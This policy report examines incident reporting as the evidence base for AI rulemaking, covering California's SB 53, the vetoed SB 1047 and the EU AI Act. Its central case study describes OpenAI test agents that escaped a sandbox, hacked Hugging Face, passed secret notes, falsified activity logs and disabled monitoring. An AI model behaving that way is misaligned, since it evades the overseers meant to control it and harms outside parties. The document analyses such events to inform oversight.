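# Incident reporting as the evidence base for later AI rulemaking

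## How incident reports are meant to lead to AI rules

In incident reporting, companies, professionals or members of the public tell an authority about events in which a product or system caused harm, or nearly did. Regulators in aviation, medicine and computer security already rely on it. Some policymakers now propose using it to regulate artificial intelligence in two steps. They would first require developers to report incidents. Once the reports show which limits are necessary, they would write binding limits on what developers may build or release. This plan assumes a lot about how companies and regulators behave, and there are decades of evidence on those assumptions from older industries.

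An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way that a reporting rule covers. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) groups the two together, counting events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment. Statutes use narrower definitions. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and each law lists what qualifies.

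### From a veto to a reporting law

The plan took its present shape in California, after a stricter bill failed to become law. In 2024 the state legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time) to oversee this work. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper,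 Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that letter as one of several calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He wrote that any solution had to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked a basis in evidence.

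Alongside the veto, Newsom announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help produce the missing analysis, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result. It came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It started from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out useless or unnecessary, but one that waits may find society unprepared or prevention no longer possible.

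Their solution was policy that produces evidence: published safety information, access for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and "adverse event reporting", the medical name for incident reporting. They called reporting systems "a starting point for regulation" that need not place any further requirement on a company. They favoured mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, starting with a tightly defined set of harms that officials widen as they learn from the reports.

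Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a duty to report incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law's strategy as starting with transparency to build the evidence base for future regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly write that SB 53 should ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policies, and that the law should not be "the final chapter" in American AI governance. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

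### The case for reporting first

*AI as Normal Technology*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest defence of the thinking behind this plan. They expect AI to spread through society much as electricity and the internet did.

1. *Nobody can say how large the risks are.* An insurer can price car accidents by counting past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe offers neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. Estimates of its probability are therefore personal judgements, and they differ by orders of magnitude.
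2. *Rules written in that state of ignorance can entrench mistakes.* Regulation creates categories, and categories are hard to undo. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" puts software that merely reads scanned forms together with software that decides who gets the job.
3. *Harm will appear gradually.* AI does most of its damage in use, and use spreads slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations also try a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail early and cheaply.
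4. *Monitoring will therefore reveal problems while there is still time to regulate them.* The precedent that Narayanan and Kapoor offer is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers.

Narayanan and Kapoor list reporting requirements among the policies that help however AI develops. Their main recommendation is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm, which they want governments to build in advance so that protection does not depend entirely on reports arriving in time. They also acknowledge weaknesses in monitoring. The best-known public database of AI incidents draws on news stories, so it shares the biases of news coverage. The cause of harm is easy to identify after a car crash but very hard to identify with social media, and they expect AI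 to produce both kinds of cases. Regulators are also slow, even when the technology is not speeding up.

The claim that harm will come gradually has since weakened somewhat. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that their argument about slow adoption was about the economy. An attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that once-hypothetical risks are now on record, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission. This evidence arrived before a catastrophe, as the argument predicts, but within about two years of the veto. And when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the state said that the event fell below SB 53's reporting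 threshold, according to Pho.

### What the critics dispute

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell include incident reporting among fifteen measures that governments could adopt at once, along with model registration and whistleblower protection. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. They grant that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. The main disagreement is over what a government should conclude while it has few reports, and how long it should wait before acting.

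Their main worry is that regulators receive a skewed sample of the evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group while subtler prejudice remains in its associations. Incident reports are better suited to outbursts than to a slightly skewed association repeated across millions of conversations, which will probably never be reported.

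Some harms also have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record helped engineers discount safety warnings. A system that recorded only completed accidents would have shown no problem with Challenger before that launch, which supports the critics. But a system built around warnings might have given them more weight.

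Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of demanding more evidence in order to delay regulation. The standard example is tobacco, for which Bommasani and colleagues give a timeline. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal requirement, a one-line warning on the packet, followed in 1966. Throughout this period, manufacturers had their own research confirming the danger. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The tobacco case undermines the second half of the two-step plan, because the rule took twelve years and was weak even though there was plenty of evidence.

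Defenders of the evidence-first position make a good case that acting early can do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The two argue that a restriction on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one on demonstrated harm, especially where a milder measure would work. For example, screening orders for synthetic biology products guards against biological attacks whether or not they involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government has a poor record of investing in such measures.

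The critics' best answer is that waiting entrenches mistakes too. Bommasani and colleagues use internet security as an example. Researchers were warning about insecure operating systems by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The press covered the incident heavily, yet policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and the underlying systems remained insecure as the network became commercial. This is a harder case for the two-step plan than Challenger, because a shortage of information can't be blamed.

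Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence can include simulations, adversarial tests and developers' own evaluations, as well as harm that has already happened. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. A legislature that accepted such evidence could act before many incident reports had accumulated. In the meantime, reporting does not itself make anything safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that under the Californian law a company may have to disclose a risk without having to reduce it.

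### The reporting chain

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. An event has to pass several steps before it becomes usable evidence, and these steps make up the reporting chain. Someone must detect the event, attribute it to the AI system, judge that the reporting rule covers it, and send the report. The authority must then analyse what it receives. Up to the point of arrival, a simple product describes the chain:

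**expected reports = events × share detected × share attributed × share reported**

The reporting fraction is the portion of all relevant events that reaches the regulator. It is the product of three shares. The share detected is the proportion of relevant events that someone detects. The share attributed is the proportion of detected events that someone traces to the AI system. The share reported is the proportion of attributed events that the company both judges reportable and reports.

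In a hypothetical year, AI agents enter computer systems without permission 400 times. The owners notice half of the intrusions (200), trace 40% of those to an AI agent (80), and report a quarter of those (20), so the reporting fraction is 5%. The next year, intrusions double to 800, but company lawyers adopt a narrower reading of the rule and the share of traced intrusions reported drops to one eighth. The regulator again receives 20 reports (800 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.125), and the problem appears stable. If intrusions had instead stayed at 400 and better logging had raised detection to three quarters, with the other first-year rates unchanged, the regulator would have received 30 reports, a 50% rise, even though intrusions had not increased.

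A regulator that knows the reporting fraction can estimate the true number of events by dividing the number of reports by that fraction. If 5% of events are reported, 20 reports imply 400 events. If the regulator knows only that the fraction is between 2% and 10%, the true number could be from 200 to 1,000. To turn even a correct count into a rate, the regulator must divide it by exposure, the amount of use that produced the events, because 800 intrusions in four million agent runs is a better record than 400 in one million.

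Reporting works worst for rare events. If ten of the 400 intrusions were much graver than the rest, and each had the same 5% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that the regulator would hear of none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Grave events are usually easier to notice, which improves the odds, but not if the intruder covers its tracks.

In practice, the chain from incident to rule can break at the reporting stage. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, even when it is mandatory. The Institute for Law & AI describes a break at the point where a company judges what is reportable. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the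 legal duty may be part of the reason.

A regulator can raise the share of incidents detected through active surveillance, which means searching records or systems for cases itself. Most reporting schemes are passive, so the regulator collects whatever people send. Bommasani and colleagues list this as an advantage because it keeps the government's costs down. But it also means that every share that determines how many incidents get reported depends on someone other than the regulator.

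### Four uses of one report

Officials can use an incident report to respond at once, enforce the law, learn how the failure happened, or write a rule, but these uses call for different kinds of reports.

Reports used for immediate response must arrive quickly, even if they lack detail. SB 53 gives companies 24 hours to report when there is an imminent threat to the public and fifteen days otherwise. Reports used for enforcement must name the company and contain facts that could be proved in court. Reports used for learning must explain causes and include near misses, which outsiders may never hear about unless someone inside the company volunteers them. Rulemakers need incident counts based on a definition that stays the same from year to year, a measure of exposure, and enough information about causes to tell which rule would have prevented the harm.

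Among the uses of incident reports, enforcement and learning conflict the most. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries, describe learning and accountability as the two ways reporting reduces harm. But a company that expects punishment has reason to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice that warns engineers not to record a design hazard in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later read it aloud. Aviation regulators addressed this problem by separating the two functions. NASA, which has no enforcement role, collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules for airlines. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, or where the law gives some protection to those who report.

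Defining which incidents must be reported raises a similar difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues value reporting because it can uncover harms that no regulator thought to list, yet they advise starting with a short, narrow list so that important reports are not lost among trivial ones. They propose revising the list periodically to serve both aims. This may work, but until the first revision the system will miss the unexpected harms it was meant to uncover.

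### The conditions for success

The two-step plan can work only if enough incidents reach the regulator and the regulator knows at least roughly what fraction of all incidents they represent. If neither condition holds, a year with few reports could mean that systems were safe or that companies didn't report incidents.

Reports must also come early enough for a rule to take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent. That time has to cover three delays: the detection lag between an event and its discovery, the time from discovery to report, and the rulemaking lag between evidence of a hazard and a binding rule in force. This requirement is easy to meet for a hazard that grows over decades, but it may be impossible to meet for one that grows with each new generation of models.

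The count must be honest, which is hard to ensure when the same company detects, attributes, interprets and reports the incidents. The count can also mislead without outright lying, as in the invented example above, where one defensible change in legal interpretation hid a doubling.

Reports of minor incidents can help regulators prevent severe ones only if small events carry information about large ones. Engineers can sometimes get this information from a precursor, an event that completes part of a known path to a severe accident, because it helps them understand the rest of the path. But where harm follows a heavy-tailed distribution, so that a few extreme events account for much of the total, a long record of minor incidents may reveal little about the worst case. The minor incidents may also have different causes from the catastrophe, so a rule that prevents them might leave the catastrophe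 just as likely.

Finally, someone must act on the reports. Reading them takes staff and money; Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Legislators must also be willing to change the law, as California's did when they amended the state's data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats came in. But requiring companies to report incidents does not require lawmakers to respond. An evidence trigger would, by setting in advance a finding or a number of incidents that obliges a regulator or legislature to act. Without one, officials can use the same reports to justify either a new rule or more study.

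## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. The state office that receives incident reports concluded that the event fell outside the reporting duty. Its conclusion depended on a definition that press accounts tend to shorten.

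### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act allows fines only for large ones that fail to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

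An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions:

1. Someone obtains, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
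4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth depend on the term "catastrophic risk." This is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

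KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This omits the fourth description, which requires no injury. The article also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to produce the deceptive behaviour itself.

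Under the first description, a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable if nobody was hurt. A separate chapter of the same act, which protects whistleblowers, has a broader version that also covers damage to property.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

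These reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the register entry for this summary, already lists due dates up to 2038. The act does not require the office to collect exposure data, such as the number of agent runs, so legislators will get a count that they cannot turn into a rate.

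Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the part of the law closest to the July attack, because the models were in internal use. But it applies only if a company has assessed the risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has reason to assess less rigorously or not at all.

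### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped and looked for the answers to the test.

- 7 May: OpenAI staff later traced the origins of the break-in to this date, when the company was testing an unreleased model. They gave the date in a conference talk that Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) covers.
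- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were communicating through an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 9 July: Agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Around 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 joined in, as Pho reports for Mission Local.
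- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company that day, still unaware that the agents were its own.
- 20 July: While investigating a break-in to its own internal systems, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and realised that the two incidents were the same. This step comes from Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
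- 21 July: OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible eleven days after they entered Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could tell that an AI agent was behind it, but only OpenAI's own investigation established whose agent it was. A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing, leaving OpenAI with only its internal investigation to go on.

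The statute does not define discovery, so it is also unclear when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If the event had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. But a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew enough on 27 June, when its staff saw the alert. The deadline would then have been 12 July, four days before Hugging Face said anything publicly.

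Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents of 26 August: OpenAI's own 37-page technical report and a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The page counts are from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the analysts work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of the analysis.

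Their remit was narrow, however. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week. They did not cover the earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to fix the problem. Pho adds that they agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The best independent evidence therefore covers the agents' actions but very little of the company's, which seriously limits its use for rulemaking. For example, a rule requiring developers to halt a test after a certain kind of alert would need evidence about the decision on 27 June to carry on.

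Outsiders may find it harder to get such evidence in future. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later fired three safety employees it accused of mishandling confidential information, one of whom had been its contact for METR and Redwood. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

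### Applying the definition

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a state legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He is plainly right about the first three descriptions. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the first and third. The second is a little closer, because the agents did two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm came nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

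The argument is over the fourth description. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, when little was public, and concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the event. Some of the information they lacked has since become public.

They first considered whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and one could argue that they had simply used every available means to solve the task. According to Pho, the investigators' report in August described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique whether or not a model can intend to deceive, and developers use logs to monitor their models, so this element now looks satisfied.

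The next element depends on what "this behavior" means in the clause about evaluations. If it means hacking, the event is exempt, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking. But the behavior described just before, in the same sentence, is deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill inside a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. The wording supports their view that this element is arguably met.

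They thought the remaining requirement, "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in did limited financial harm and was a long way from killing 50 people. They also point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the damage it could do, so the phrase can't simply mean greater capability. The statute also gives no baseline for the increase, which could be measured against the previous model or against what experts believed the week before. One of the three investigators called the event "a major warning shot" in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which suggests that it raised at least one well-informed person's estimate of the danger. An official could reasonably reply that the attack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it.

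Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text did not require it. He also testified 16 days before the investigators published their evidence about falsified logs. A developer that discovered such an event on 20 July would have had to decide by 4 August whether it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Outside experts with access to the company's records took three weeks longer to publish anything. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem: an incident report should supply the facts that show how dangerous an event was, but a company needs those facts to know whether it must report. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, so all three states have the same problem.

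### The argument over the threshold

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended its reading, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The argument has some merit. Criminals constantly attack AI companies, as they do other large companies, and a law that covered every stolen password would make the few reports that matter hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues, whose work shaped the law, had advised starting with a short list of harms to avoid this problem.

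The state also lost little in this case. A mandatory report due on 4 August would have given officials a short, confidential statement two weeks after OpenAI had publicly described what happened. The voluntary disclosures that followed were far more detailed than the law could have required.

But the critics did not make the demand that this defence answers. The July attack was a cybersecurity incident in which the AI company's own model was the attacker. That category is much smaller than incidents "involving an AI company", and a definition could cover such attacks without covering every incident in the larger category. Arnold and Llerena would require a report for loss of control or deception even without injury or proof of increased risk.

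Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for reporting an incident when the legislature passed it. This partly vindicates the office, since it applied the threshold that legislators had knowingly set. But Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Because the threshold is so high, a lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are complying.

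OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint against the company. If the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, the milder cases among those 80 presumably didn't either. The first annual summary could then include no incidents at OpenAI for a year in which the company acknowledged losing control of its agents dozens of times.

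Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, was less concerned with reporting. He regretted that the veto of SB 1047 had meant losing mandatory audits and a duty to prevent loss-of-control incidents like this one. He also thought the investigators' report was good but contained almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. SB 53 omits both subjects by design, and a wider definition of an incident would not address either complaint.

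Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Pho quotes him without naming the pathways, and no agency has had to interpret the bill because it never became law. Wiener also has an interest in this claim, as the vetoed bill's author and a candidate for Congress.

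Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have "covered" the incident is plausible if he meant oversight, but weaker if he meant prevention. The bill would have required annual outside audits whether or not an incident had occurred. An auditor might well have examined OpenAI's test environment, and would have had a legal mandate, whereas METR and Redwood had an invitation. But an annual audit could also have missed a flaw in a test environment that the company changed between visits. The bill would also have required a kill switch, a way to shut a model down, but someone has to decide to use it, and OpenAI's staff had the chance to stop the evaluation on 27 June and let it run. SB 1047 had its own incident reporting rules, but it is uncertain whether officials would have interpreted them broadly enough to apply. A former OpenAI employee made a more modest claim to Mission Local, that the bill would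 have sped up state policy by about two years. That would have given regulators practice before July, which seems the most believable benefit.

### What public disclosure set off

Officials found other ways to act. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). In their letter, they accused the company of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

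California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

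The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might count differently, but the order to change practices is probably the larger threat to OpenAI.

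Bonta's case seems to conflict with Snow's testimony. The complaint describes OpenAI's testing as a danger to almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection, but another part of the state government had found that the attack was not serious enough to report. Both can be true, since a public nuisance need not threaten 50 lives. Still, it is strange that the state can sue a company over an event that the company had no duty to report to it.

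The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI and other developers. According to Duball, reports that it would probably escalate the inquiry came out the day before Bonta announced the subpoena. The inquiry covers more than one company, so the Hugging Face attack was probably only part of the reason for it.

The investigations gather evidence about past conduct under existing laws, and the lawsuit is over whether one company broke those laws. Neither is rulemaking, which sets out in advance what every developer may and may not do. A court order could work like a rule for OpenAI, perhaps by requiring certain safeguards during tests. Other developers might copy those safeguards to stay out of trouble, but they would have no legal duty to do so. Around the end of September, the White House agreed with leading developers on a safety framework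 that includes independent audits, but Duball describes it as nonbinding.

The investigations produced evidence that SB 53 had not, including the figure of more than 80 losses of control. But they may also make companies less willing to volunteer information. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that while reporting stayed voluntary, the companies that disclosed most would attract the most scrutiny. Mandatory reporting with a lower threshold would at least expose competitors that disclose less to the same scrutiny.

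Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can't change that definition either, because the act lets the office make regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of California's. OpenAI's executives, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack, but the legislature would have to pass another law to change which incidents developers must report.

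## The EU AI Act's serious-incident duties

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It sent no formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, and news organisations contradict one another about a third event, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The same legal definition applied each time, so the three events are a fair test of how much reporting depends on a company's own judgement.

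### Two duties and one definition

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants, or as a safety component in a product such as a medical device. They must report to the market surveillance authority (a national product regulator) of the member state where the incident occurred.

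Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Their reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

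Both duties rely on Article 3(49). It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
3. a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

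Many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act, and companies have complained about the confusion (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission's draft guidance narrows the fourth outcome a little. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), whether harm to property counts depends partly on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, while environmental harm means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

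The word "indirectly" widens the definition a good deal. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor who trusts the result withholds treatment, the system has indirectly led to any harm that follows. Any malfunction that seriously injures one person can qualify in Europe, whereas SB 53 covers a single injury only when someone has tampered with or stolen a model's weights or the developer has lost control of the model. But the European definition requires actual harm, so it has no equivalent of SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers.

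### Deadlines under Article 73

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It therefore can't put off reporting until it is certain of the cause. For a death, mere suspicion is enough. Whatever the state of its inquiries, the provider must also report within a fixed time after it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

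- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. The Act therefore requires the regulator to respond, which SB 53 does not, but this duty concerns the product in question and not the rules for other products.

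If this worked as written, the Commission would hear of serious incidents from every member state, but its records would still have gaps. Article 73 requires makers of AI medical devices, and some providers that already report under equivalent EU laws, to notify only breaches of fundamental rights. A death after an AI misdiagnosis could therefore appear in medical-device records but not in the AI count. Like SB 53, Article 73 also doesn't require providers to report exposure.

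### The postponement

Article 73 was due to start on 2 August 2026. The published text of the article and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) both give August 2026 as the date. But in the summer of 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that this moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A Commission consultation, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), gives 2 December 2027 as the start of one of these duties, which is to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

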